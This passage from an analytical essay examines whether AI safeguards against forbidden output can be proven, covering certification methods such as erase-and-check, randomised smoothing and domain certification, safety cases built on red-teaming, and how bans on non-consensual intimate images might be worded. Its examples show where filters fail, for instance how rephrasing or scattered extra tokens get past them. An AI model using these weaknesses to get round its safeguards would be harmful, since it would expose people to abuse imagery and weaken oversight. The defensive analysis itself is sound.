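A provider's past successes are seldom strong evidence that its next system will be reliable. If a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini calculate a probability of $11/12$ that the next one will also be reliable, leaving about an 8% chance that it won't be. The calculation also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and they note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. AI safeguards lack even that record of success, since the UK AI Security Institute has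 found universal jailbreaks in every system it has attacked. An inspector should therefore be sceptical of a system in which a less experienced team found none.

Evidence about how a system works can be stronger than a clean test record. If an image service can return only pictures from a fixed catalogue, the inspector has good reason, before running any test, to expect that it won't generate a new forbidden image. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof concerns a formal description of a product, which may differ from the real product and its surroundings. They expect good tests, a good history and a sound design together to justify more confidence than any one of them alone, but not dramatically more.

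Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, think expert opinion will inevitably play a role in such claims, and try to make that role explicit. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case and that doing so helps reduce risk, though he doubts that it is practical in every case.

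Regulators of dangerous machines have adapted to this limit. Littlewood and Strigini report that aviation guidance relied on good development practice rather than numerical targets for software errors, because no available method could verify such targets with enough confidence. Under British nuclear guidelines, a plant's safety analysis could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. For the image service, that failure rate would mean one forbidden image a day. About 30,000 clean tests would support a claim that the rate was no higher, as long as users kept sending requests like the ones in the test.

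## Can a mathematical certificate give the guarantee?

A certificate is a mathematical proof that a system's failures stay within a bound, given stated assumptions. Unlike a test record, it can cover inputs that nobody has tried. The impossibility theorems don't rule out certificates, because a certificate can allow some failures or limit what the user may change. Researchers have proved several for language models, but none shows that a general-purpose system will never produce forbidden content. One does give very strong bounds for a chatbot with a single narrow job.

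### Deleting words and checking again

A user can sometimes get a forbidden request past a filter by adding meaningless text to it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proved a guarantee against this for a method called erase-and-check. It works with any filter that labels requests as harmful or harmless. The simplest version has three steps:

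1. Run the filter on the whole request.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what remains. Repeat this until $d$ tokens are gone.
3. Block the request if the filter judged any of these versions harmful.

Suppose a bookshop's chatbot must not reveal how a novel ends. Each word is one token, and $d$ is 3. The filter recognises "tell me the ending" as forbidden, but two extra words confuse it:

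| Words deleted | Version that the filter checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | tell me the ending banana seven | Allowed |
| 1 | tell me the ending banana | Allowed |
| 2 | tell me the ending | Forbidden |
| 3 | tell me the | Allowed |

One version is forbidden, so the method blocks the request. Adding any other two words at the end would also have failed, because deleting them restores the original.

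The general proof is just as short. Let $P$ be a harmful request and $\alpha$ the added text, with at most $d$ tokens. One of the versions that the method checks is $P$ itself, so the method is at least as likely to block $P+\alpha$ as the filter is to block $P$. Averaged over a collection $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful requests, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}\left[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}\left[\text{filter}(P)\right] \quad \text{for all } |\alpha|\le d$$

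where each function is 1 if it labels its input harmful and 0 if not.

The proof applies only if the original request appears intact inside the longer one. "How does the book finish" asks for the same information, but no deletion turns it into "tell me the ending". The filter may still recognise the new wording, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the harmful request itself to future work. In this example, the guarantee also wouldn't cover four added words, or words added at the beginning.

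The right-hand side of the inequality is the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, which testers can measure without running any attacks. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 such requests, and a smaller classifier trained for the task detected all 120 it was tested on. These are also the certified detection rates for any value of $d$. But by the rule of three, a perfect score on 120 requests is compatible with a miss rate of up to 2.5% on new requests of the same kind.

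A larger $d$ makes the method slower and gives the filter more chances to wrongly flag a harmless request, though it doesn't weaken the guarantee. Kumar and colleagues found that with $d=20$, the two filters passed 97% and 98% of harmless prompts. If the hypothetical image-editing service wrongly blocked 2% of ordinary requests, it would turn away about 200,000 a day.

The method can also handle tokens that the attacker scatters throughout the request, but it then has to delete every possible combination of tokens. With the smaller classifier, the average time per prompt grew quickly:

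| Most tokens deleted | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 4.59 |
| 6 | 28.11 |

Those prompts had about 14 tokens on average. Deleting up to six tokens from a 100-token request gives about 1.27 billion possible versions, so this form of the guarantee is practical only for short requests and very few added tokens. It also covers only text, while the image-editing service receives a photograph with each request.

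### Averaging over random changes

Randomised smoothing covers some changes to the request itself. The system makes many randomly altered copies of the request, runs a detector on each and averages the verdicts. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) analyses alterations that hide random tokens and alterations that replace them with other tokens.

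Let $f(z)$ be the detector's score for an altered copy $z$, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The smoothed score of a request $x$ is the average

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(z)\right]$$

and the system blocks the request if this is above a threshold. Suppose each token has a probability $\beta$ of being hidden, and an attacker replaces $d$ tokens to produce a new request $x'$. With probability $\beta^d$, all the replaced tokens are hidden, and the copy looks exactly as it would have without the attack. In the other cases, the worst that can happen is that the detector misses the request every time. Therefore

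$$g(x') \;\ge\; g(x) - (1-\beta^d)$$

If $\beta$ is 0.9 and the original request has a smoothed score of 0.95, its score after five replacements is at least 0.54, which is above a threshold of 0.5. After six replacements, the bound falls to 0.48 and the certificate no longer applies.

The detector must recognise a forbidden request with 90% of its words hidden, which is difficult. Hiding only half of them would make this easier, but replacing a single word would then lower the bound to 0.45.

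The certified changes are small in practice. Using random replacement, Chen and colleagues certified a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens on a standard set of harmful requests. A detector based on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41, but only for attacks confined to a reserved stretch of text. Changing "tell me the ending" to "how does the book finish" keeps only the word "the", so a certificate for two replaced tokens wouldn't cover it.

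Smoothing also increases the computation each request needs, as *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) acknowledges, because the detector has to run on many copies. The system can only estimate the average from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence below 100%.

Randomised defences often look much stronger in attack tests than anyone can prove them to be. *SmoothLLM* (2023) describes a jailbreak defence that borrows the idea of random changes. When Chen and colleagues attacked three models with this defence, the models still refused 62% to 68% of harmful requests, compared with at most 2% under the defences that used no randomness. Chen and colleagues are cautious about the higher figures because random changes can prevent an automated search from finding attacks that exist. A better search could therefore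 lower these figures, but it can't disprove a correct certificate.

### Comparing the answer with a narrow model

A provider can also bound what comes out of the system, whatever goes in. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, did this for chatbots that should stay on one topic. Their method, VALID, combines a capable model $L$ with a small "guide" model $G$ that has learned only from texts on the permitted topic. It works as follows:

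1. $L$ writes an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$.
2. The system calculates $L(y\mid x)$, the probability that $L$ gives this answer to this prompt. It also calculates $G(y)$, the probability that the guide gives to the same text without seeing the prompt.
3. If $\log_2\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN_y$, the system returns the answer. Here $N_y$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $k$ is a threshold that the provider chooses.
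4. Otherwise the system tries again. After $T$ failed attempts, it declines to answer.

Let $M(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the complete system returns $y$. The theorem is that

$$M(y\mid x) \;\le\; 2^{kN_y}\cdot T\cdot G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

The bound holds for one attempt because the system never returns a $y$ that fails the test in step 3, and any $y$ that passes has $L(y\mid x)$ at most $2^{kN_y}G(y)$. With $T$ attempts, the probability of returning $y$ is at most $T$ times larger.

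The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so no choice of prompt can raise the bound. A jailbreak may make $L$ almost certain to write an off-topic answer, but this increases the ratio in step 3, so the system rejects the answer.

Suppose $k$ is 3, $T$ is 1 and the answer has ten tokens. If the guide gives an off-topic answer an average probability of one in 1,000 per token, the bound is $(8/1000)^{10}$, or about $10^{-21}$. If it gives an on-topic answer an average of one in ten per token, the bound is about 11%, which hardly restricts the system.

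Each bound applies to one exact answer. A forbidden message can be worded in an enormous number of ways, and the chance of getting any of them may be as large as the sum of their bounds. Emde and colleagues accept that nobody can calculate this sum in practice, and instead report the largest bound for any single answer in a finite collection of off-topic answers.

They suggest that with a bound of roughly $10^{-9}$, a provider handling ten requests a second could limit off-topic answers from such a collection to about one a year. That rate is right for one particular answer. If the collection contains 1,000 answers that each reach the bound, the system could produce answers from it about 1,000 times a year.

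A stronger promise would cover all forbidden answers of ten tokens together. With the same $k$ and $T$, the bounds for these answers add up to $2^{30}$, or about a billion, times the guide's probability of producing one of them. To keep the total below one in a million, the guide's probability has to be below about $10^{-15}$. Showing this by sampling from the guide would take about 3,000 trillion clean samples, so a provider would need another argument, for example that the guide's vocabulary lacks the necessary words.

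The main experiment used Llama-3-8B to answer medical questions, with a guide about 40 times smaller. When Emde and colleagues set $k$ so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic answers, at least 95% of off-topic answers had a bound below $10^{-10}$. Tests with Shakespeare's plays and computing news gave the same result.

Bounding every off-topic answer in the medical test collection reduces performance more. At a bound of $10^{-5}$, the system wrongly rejected 15% of on-topic answers, and its score on medical exam-style questions fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. At a bound of $10^{-10}$, the score fell to 47.7%.

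The guide resists jailbreaks because it is not given the prompt, but this also means it can't be used to check whether an answer suits the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year," which is a good answer to a question about tax reports but a terrible one to a question about how often to shower. The guide may also fail to distinguish a sentence from its opposite. A medical chatbot with this certificate could therefore give dangerous advice that sounds like ordinary medical text.

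### Bounds from a calibration set

Conformal methods use a set of known examples, the calibration set, to limit the chance of an error on the next example. Suppose a provider collects 99 forbidden requests, scores them with a classifier, and then blocks every future request that scores at least as high as the lowest of the 99. If the next forbidden request comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it scores below all the others and gets through is therefore at most 1%.

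This works even with a bad classifier, though the provider would then block many lawful requests. It requires exchangeability, which means every order of the 100 requests is equally likely. A user who keeps rewording a request until it gets a low score breaks this assumption.

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, apply the approach to generated answers. Their system checks an answer claim by claim as the model writes it. If a guardrail model (here a classifier that labels text by type of harm) objects to a claim, the system goes back and writes that claim again. The finished answer gets a risk score

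$$R_G(x,y)=1-G(\text{safe}\mid x,y)$$

where $G$ now stands for the guardrail, and the last term is the probability it gives to the label "safe". The provider runs the system on $N$ calibration prompts and calculates the average risk $\hat{R}$. The certificate then gives an upper bound $\hat{r}$ with confidence $1-\delta$. It takes the lower of two bounds, one of which solves

$$\hat{R}\ln\frac{\hat{R}}{\hat{r}}+(1-\hat{R})\ln\frac{1-\hat{R}}{1-\hat{r}}=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

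If every calibration answer has a risk of zero, this becomes $(1-\hat{r})^N=\delta$, the equation behind the rule of three. With 1,000 prompts, 95% confidence and an average risk of 2%, the bound is a little over 3%. The certificate therefore extends the statistics of a clean test record to risk scores between 0 and 1, and is just as weak against requests unlike those in the test.

The theorem states that the risk of an output stays below $\hat{r}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, but its proof supports only a bound on the average risk, because it relies on inequalities about averages. Suppose one answer in 20 has a risk of 100% and the others have a risk of 0%. The average is 5%, so a bound of 7% on the average would be correct, but 5% of individual answers would still exceed it. The bound also applies to the guardrail's score rather than the true failure rate.

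Kang and colleagues tested the method on two standard collections of harmful prompts, with machine-generated jailbreak text added. Two existing guardrail models, LlamaGuard3 and ShieldGemma, supplied the risk scores, so the bounds don't depend on human judgements of the answers. A second theorem lets a provider compare many settings of the system and keep those that meet a chosen limit. With the limit at 10%, the measured average risk score stayed below it for every setting tested. If an average score of 10% meant that a tenth of the answers were forbidden, the image-editing service would produce 1,000 forbidden images a day.

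The method took about seven seconds per answer, or less than five when the system stored intermediate calculations. Generating ten answers and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds and gave a higher average risk.

The bound doesn't survive a deliberate change in the mix of requests. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new attack strategies may compromise safety after deployment. If a share $\lambda$ of requests comes from a new source about which the provider knows nothing, the most it can say about the average risk is that it is at most

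$$(1-\lambda)\,\hat{r}+\lambda$$

In the earlier example, 2,000 of the 10,000 people seeking forbidden images adopted a new jailbreak, so $\lambda=0.2$ and a certified bound of 3% becomes 22.4%. The provider can add the jailbreak to its calibration set and calculate a new bound, but users can then move on to another jailbreak. The provider also can't know $\lambda$ in advance.

### The promises compared

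The table sets out what each method proves and which of the four promises it comes closest to.

| Method | What the theorem promises | What the user may do | Closest promise | Outside its reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | The method blocks altered requests at least as often as its filter blocks the originals | Add up to $d$ tokens | Bounded-attacker guarantee | A rephrased request |
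| Randomised smoothing | The detector's average score stays above the threshold, with stated confidence | Replace a few tokens | Bounded-attacker guarantee | A request with most of its words changed |
| Domain certification | Each exact answer has at most a stated probability | Send any prompt | Absolute guarantee, but with a tolerance for failure and a separate bound for each answer | A harmful answer that resembles permitted text |
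| C-SafeGen | The average guardrail score stays below a bound, with stated confidence | Send requests from the same mix as the calibration set | Average-rate guarantee | A jailbreak that appears after calibration |

The two bounded-attacker guarantees assume a limit on how much of the text an attacker changes, not on the skill or time the change takes. Erase-and-check with $d=20$ covers 20 tokens that confuse a filter, even if finding them takes a computer hours. The theorem doesn't cover rephrasing the request, which takes a person ten seconds. A regulator who thinks of attackers in terms of effort would find this certificate hard to use.

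### A label and a legal category

The proof for erase-and-check doesn't depend on any definition of harm. The theorem would still hold if the filter flagged every request with an even number of letters. Similarly, C-SafeGen certifies a guardrail's score, whatever the guardrail has learned to detect.

Let $F$ again be the set of outputs that the law forbids, and $\hat{F}$ the set that the classifier labels as forbidden. For any input $x$,

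$$\Pr\left[S(x)\in F\right] \;\le\; \Pr\left[S(x)\in\hat{F}\right] + \Pr\left[S(x)\in F\setminus\hat{F}\right]$$

A certificate about the classifier's label limits only the first term on the right. The second term covers forbidden outputs that the classifier labels acceptable. A provider has to estimate that term another way, such as by having people who know the relevant facts review a sample. In the case of the photograph of Anna that her former partner uploaded, the relevant fact is her refusal, which the image doesn't show. If the classifier allows intimate images of adults, the second term includes every such image made without consent, however small the first term is.

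Using the same model to filter and score answers can make the gap harder to notice. In C-SafeGen's definitions, the guardrail that decides which claims to rewrite also scores the finished answer. The system therefore keeps rewriting until this guardrail scores the answer as safe, even if the score is wrong and the answer is harmful. Kim and colleagues' toxicity experiment was an extreme case because its filter and grader were the same program.

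The legal category can also change while its label stays the same. If a court decides that a certain kind of swimwear picture counts as intimate, $F$ grows. The theorem about $\hat{F}$ remains true, but it now covers a smaller share of what the law forbids.

### Why narrow systems get stronger bounds

The second term in the inequality can be zero if the provider defines $\hat{F}$ as everything outside a narrow permitted domain. The provider then only has to show that the domain contains nothing forbidden, rather than build a classifier that recognises every kind of forbidden content. In the extreme case, a bank's help line gives only 200 approved answers, and lawyers can read them all.

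Domain certification extends this idea to systems that write new text. The bound is stronger when the guide assigns a lower probability to a forbidden answer. A medical chatbot's guide is trained only on medical text, so it can assign a tiny probability to each token of an answer about tax fraud. A general assistant would need a guide that assigns reasonably high probabilities to text on almost any topic, because customers ask about almost anything.

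Suppose this general guide gives the tokens of a forbidden answer an average probability of one in 20, compared with one in 1,000 for the narrow guide. In the earlier ten-token example, the bound for a single wording rises from about $10^{-21}$ to about one in 10,000. If the average probability is one in eight, the bound is 1 and the certificate provides no guarantee. The provider could lower $k$ to compensate, but the system would then reject more of the answers that customers want.

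Emde and colleagues tested VALID only on text. It needs an exact probability for each output, which many image generators don't calculate for a finished picture. If someone solved that problem, a kitchen-planning tool could use a guide trained on pictures of empty kitchens. That guide should assign a very low probability to any picture of a person, so the tool wouldn't need to judge anyone's age or consent.

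The image-editing service is much harder to certify. Its customers upload portraits and beach photographs, so its guide would have to treat real faces and bare skin as normal. The company might get a strong bound for furniture and landscape pictures by moving them to a separate tool, but people looking for intimate images would use the original tool, where the bound would be weaker.

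## How can evidence be assembled into a safety case?

A safety case combines pieces of evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The image-editing company would need several pieces because a clean test record doesn't show how quickly it would fix a new jailbreak, and a certificate for a classifier doesn't show whether the classifier runs on all of the company's traffic. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already write safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that AI developers should borrow more of those engineers' methods.

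### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with one broad claim and breaks it into narrower claims that someone can check. Suppose the broad claim is that a hotel's fire door will hold back a fire for 30 minutes. One narrower claim is that the door's model lasts 30 minutes, and the evidence is a laboratory test. Another is that the hotel installed that model, and the evidence is a delivery record. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the narrower claims to the broad one.

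A defeater is a fact that would undermine a step in the argument. If guests wedge the door open, the laboratory result and the delivery record are still correct, but the door won't hold back a fire. The hotel then needs to add the claim that the door stays shut, and evidence for it.

A safety case that depends on several claims can be weak even if each claim seems well supported, because small doubts add up. If a case has five necessary claims, each with a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 25%.

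### Turning red-team hours into expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help an amateur cause large-scale harm. The top-level claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not increase expected harm above a stated threshold, measured for example in deaths or money lost per year. Because expected harm is an average over possible outcomes, the claim allows for some successful misuse.

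Four main claims support it:

- The assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm. A novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000.
- The developer's tests do not overstate how well the safeguards work.
- The developer corrects the system within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the threshold.
- The safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

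Most of the work goes into the claim about testing. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route to harm, with about as many requests per stage as a real attacker would send. They keep the set from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune them to pass this particular test.

A red team then tries to get answers. Its members can reword the requests, start with the easiest ones and buy jailbreaks that criminals sell online. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). This produces a curve for each member showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time.

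Suppose one tester gets no banned answers for 40 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and gets 50 in the next two. Another gets one an hour from the start. If a weapons project needs 50 answers, the two testers take similar times, 42 and 50 hours. But if a single answer counts as a breach, the safeguards held for 40 hours against the first tester and only one hour against the second.

Account bans would interrupt these measurements, so Clymer and colleagues assess them separately. In the main test, the system notifies testers when it would have banned them, lets them continue and adds time to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts adjust that figure to account for illegal methods, which testers can't use. If a new account takes six hours to obtain, five bans add 30 hours to the curve, but if it requires only a new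 email address, they add a few minutes.

The developer still has to judge whether the extra time is enough to discourage people. Clymer and colleagues use an "uplift model", which calculates the expected harm per year as

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts per year and $D$ is the average damage from a successful one. The function $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to spend on an attempt, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$. The developer calculates $R$ for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds.

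The red team's results change $p(t)$. If an attacker makes $Q$ requests a day to an unguarded assistant, and evading the safeguards for $r$ requests takes an extra $E(r)$ days, then

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

With safeguards, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. Suppose 100 people a year start such a project, and an unguarded assistant gives anyone who persists for 60 days a 10% chance of success. If 30 of them persist that long, about three succeed each year. If evading the safeguards adds 90 days and only five people persist for 150 days, the figure falls to 0.5. If 0.2 a year would have succeeded without the assistant, the safeguards have cut its contribution from 2.8 successes a year to 0.3. In this model, breakable safeguards can still do a lot of good because most people give up.

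Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and concede that some are false. They argue that a developer can choose cautious values, so that any errors overstate the risk.

### When someone finds a new jailbreak

A test before launch provides little evidence about jailbreaks that users discover later, so the example also includes three policies. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. The red team keeps working after the release and searches social media and black markets for new jailbreaks. If the forecast risk approaches the threshold, the developer improves the safeguards within a month or restricts access.

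To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly removed all protection. Attempts at large-scale harm take weeks or months, so the risk rose gradually and crossed the threshold only after three months. With those example values, a developer that reacted within a month would have acted before the risk crossed the threshold. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract additional attempts, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak makes the news.

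### The same argument for the image-editing service

Clymer and colleagues warn that their kind of safety case is hard to justify when a small number of requests can do significant harm. They also leave open how to handle harms that happen too quickly for the developer to respond. The image-editing service has both difficulties, because one request can produce a forbidden image in seconds.

Safeguards against weapons also have different aims from an absolute ban. When Anthropic activated its stronger protections in May 2025, it said they did not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or the extraction of single, commonly available facts. Under an absolute ban, those failures would also be violations, and a provider could not show compliance with an argument about expected harm.

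The structure is still useful for a weaker claim. Suppose the company claims that users will obtain fewer than 5,000 forbidden images over the next year. It would need at least the following:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The company has identified every route to the model | An inventory of apps, business customers and staff tools | A partner's app that returns pictures without the output classifier |
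| The test requests resemble what users try | Samples of blocked requests and complaints, which specialists in image abuse have reviewed | A new kind of request that spreads after launch |
| The tested safeguards are the ones that customers meet | Version records, and identical test requests on every platform | A filter that someone has switched off for part of the traffic |
| The red team is at least as good as the people who find and publish jailbreaks | Testers' skills, hours, pay and access | A user who finds in a day what the team missed in a month |
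| The grader recognises forbidden images | Human review of a sample, and consent records if the service allows intimate images | An image that looks lawful but shows someone who refused |
| The company repairs failures in time | A log of when each jailbreak appeared, when staff noticed it and when the repair worked | A jailbreak that circulates in a private group |

The calculation is simpler than for weapons. The company mainly needs to know how long it takes to get the first forbidden image and how many people are willing to try for that long. If it takes five hours and ten people a day are willing to spend that long, the service produces at least ten forbidden images a day. Someone who has found a jailbreak may make hundreds more.

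The repair schedule in Clymer and colleagues' test would be misleading here. Their developer repairs weaknesses every 24 hours in normal operation, but during the test it also does so after every three requests that a tester fulfils. They consider this fair because experts judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day. An image editor's user can use every picture, so the company would have to let testers exploit a jailbreak for as long as a real repair takes.

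For intimate images of adults, the weakest claim is probably the one about repairs, at least if the service blocks all such images and so avoids the question of consent. The service's ordinary failures account for 3,650 of the 5,000 images. A jailbreak that yields 1,000 a day would use up the other 1,350 in about 32 hours. If the repair took a month, as in the weapons example, the jailbreak would yield 30,000. For CSAM, the claim about the red team is even weaker, because in many countries nobody can legally gather the evidence for it.

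### Attacking the argument before relying on it

In a Google DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues distinguish two kinds of safety case. In an inability case, developers argue that their system lacks the dangerous capability. The designers of a kitchen-planning tool might argue this if the tool couldn't draw people. If a system has the capability, its developers need a case based on its safeguards, which is the only kind available to the image-editing company.

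For such a case, Shah and colleagues red-team the written argument itself. Testers identify its assumptions, for example that a classifier detects a certain kind of request, and look for examples where those assumptions fail. The developer then decides whether the argument still holds or the safeguards need more work.

Testing assumptions produces a list of those that failed and those that have survived so far, whereas Clymer and colleagues aim for an estimate of harm. Shah and colleagues expect early AI safety cases to rely heavily on qualitative evidence, because methods for turning stress tests into a clear numerical basis for release are underdeveloped. The uplift model is one attempt at such a method. For the image service, testing assumptions would often be quicker than estimating harm. A tester who sends the same forbidden request through every app could find a missing filter in an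 afternoon.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) describes a process for developers to follow, in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, and against whom.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, and have third parties either produce some of it or assess it.
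4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

The first step is to turn a rule for users into a requirement for the system. For example, "Users must not make intimate images of other people" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from making them". A company that writes down the requirement before testing will find it harder to weaken it after seeing the results.

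However, the process has no pass mark, so a company could follow all five steps and still accept weak evidence. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* acknowledges that developers need to know what to measure and which threshold to set for a given level of risk. It presents the worked example, which the Institute's staff co-wrote, as one way to work these out.

### A published safeguard case from 2026

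Anthropic's February 2026 risk report makes an argument of this kind about known chemical and biological weapons. It concludes that the contribution of Anthropic's models to catastrophic risk in this area is "very low but not negligible".

The argument rests on the assumption that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks that don't degrade the answers. It acknowledges that short conversations might also help an attacker significantly, which would lower its confidence in its safeguards. The report also covers other ways around the classifiers, including private jailbreaks, stolen model weights and misuse of a trusted customer's account.

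The evidence on the main threat was good. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since May 2025. The companies it pays to search hidden parts of the internet had found none either, although Anthropic admits they may have failed to get into the right places. Bounty participants and outside testers had found some privately, and fixing these took longer than Anthropic had hoped.

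Anthropic earlier predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. A weapons project that needs months of help might stall under those conditions. But if an image service produced 1,000 forbidden images on each day a jailbreak was available, that limit would allow 36,500 to 73,000 a year.

A serious defeater emerged later, when Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its blocking classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). About 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

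The February report's section on exemptions lists a life-sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, a product for people with US security clearances, and a few hundred other users. The published text doesn't mention the feedback platforms, though Anthropic removed some material from that section. The disclosure doesn't show that anyone misused the access. It also doesn't affect the red-team results for the public product, but those results provide no evidence about traffic that never passed through the classifiers.

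### Evidence that arrives after launch

An ongoing bug bounty pays outsiders to report jailbreaks they might otherwise use, sell or publish. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a deployed system. According to the risk report, the program has more than 100 active participants a month. The report also includes a defeater for this evidence, which is that someone who finds a jailbreak may never report it if it is worth more to a buyer than the bounty pays.

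An incident log shows how much damage jailbreaks do between discovery and repair. If users find $j$ jailbreaks a year, each yields $v$ images a day and each lasts $d$ days, the yearly total is

$$j \times v \times d$$

If six jailbreaks each produce 1,000 images a day and take three days to fix, they produce 18,000 images in total, about five times as many as the service's ordinary failures. Halving the repair time would prevent 9,000 images, more than twice as many as eliminating every ordinary failure. The log will miss some incidents because many victims never learn that an image of them exists.

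Response times also depend on deciding which problems are urgent. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model for 19 days because of a jailbreak and restored it on 1 July 2026. It then proposed a five-level scale for rating cyber jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work, and how easy they are to use and to discover. An image company could adapt the scale, but it should give less weight to how widely a jailbreak works, because one that works on a single type of photograph can still harm thousands of people.

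Independent auditors can look for mistakes that a developer's own staff missed. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic credits British and American government testers with finding blind spots in its filters. The testers also built a program that turned a less effective jailbreak into a universal one, and questioned Anthropic's assumptions about evidence, monitoring and response.

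A system's safeguards need re-testing because they change often. Anthropic runs a dedicated bounty before it deploys a significant change to its classifiers, and regularly sends identical prompts to its own platform, Amazon's and Google's to check that all three block the same content. Evidence can also lose value when the system stays the same. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that Anthropic's newest safeguards had withstood universal jailbreaks in testing by January 2026, and that the UK AI Security Institute developed a new attack method the next month.

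### Objections to safety cases

Clymer and colleagues argue that a red team only has to be better than real attackers, not representative of them. The developer in their safety case hires testers with proven skills, pays bonuses for success and drops those who do much worse than the others. None of the testers own shares in the company, so they don't profit from a launch.

This reply is fairly convincing for weapons, where the case concerns a limited number of novices working alone. It is less convincing for the image service, which receives 10,000 forbidden requests a day, because only one sender has to outperform the red team and publish the method. A large bounty programme narrows the gap between the red team and these users, but the company would still do better to state which attackers its evidence covers.

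The numbers in the risk model can also be challenged, because experts have to estimate how many people will attempt something that almost nobody has done. Clymer and colleagues themselves call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They think it is generally more helpful than no model, but warn that overly cautious values could raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

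The objection is weaker for the image service, which can estimate attempts and patience from its own records of thousands of forbidden requests a day. Those records will omit requests that its classifiers don't recognise, so the company should also review a random sample of ordinary traffic. However, data can't determine whether 5,000 forbidden images a year is acceptable.

The hardest objection to answer is that developers assess themselves. In the worked example, expert judgement supports the argument in seven places, including the choice of requests and the values in the risk model, and a company that wants to launch has a reason to choose experts who will agree with it. The evidence that safeguards will stay in place consists mostly of the developer's own commitments.

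Defenders can reply that a safety case at least makes these judgements visible, so others can challenge them. The AI Security Institute recommends giving the justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version with sensitive details removed. Outsiders can also compare companies' published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) did this for 12 companies using 65 criteria, but such comparisons assess what companies have committed to, not whether their filters are running.

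Publication also has limits. Anthropic removed one threat scenario from its February report. That may be sensible if describing the scenario would help attackers, but it prevents readers from judging that part of the argument. A regulator could require confidential access to the full text. Even the full text might not have revealed the unfiltered contractor traffic, which an auditor could have found only by checking Anthropic's systems and records.

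## How should a ban be worded when perfect prevention cannot be shown?

Some forbidden images can be expected even when a system has a good safety case, so legislators have to decide who is responsible for them. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows that EU governments disagreed about this in February 2026. Spain wanted to prohibit systems that depict real people in intimate situations without their consent "with the objective, or the effect" of creating a false appearance, if significant harm was at least reasonably likely. France wanted to prohibit systems "designed to" generate such content.

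The hypothetical image-editing service would comply with the French wording because its designers built it to retouch photographs. Each of its ten daily failures could breach the Spanish wording, because the effect alone would be enough. Spain called its proposal a red line. Ireland supported a ban on systems that "enable" the material but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Finland opposed new prohibitions because they could delay the rest of the law.

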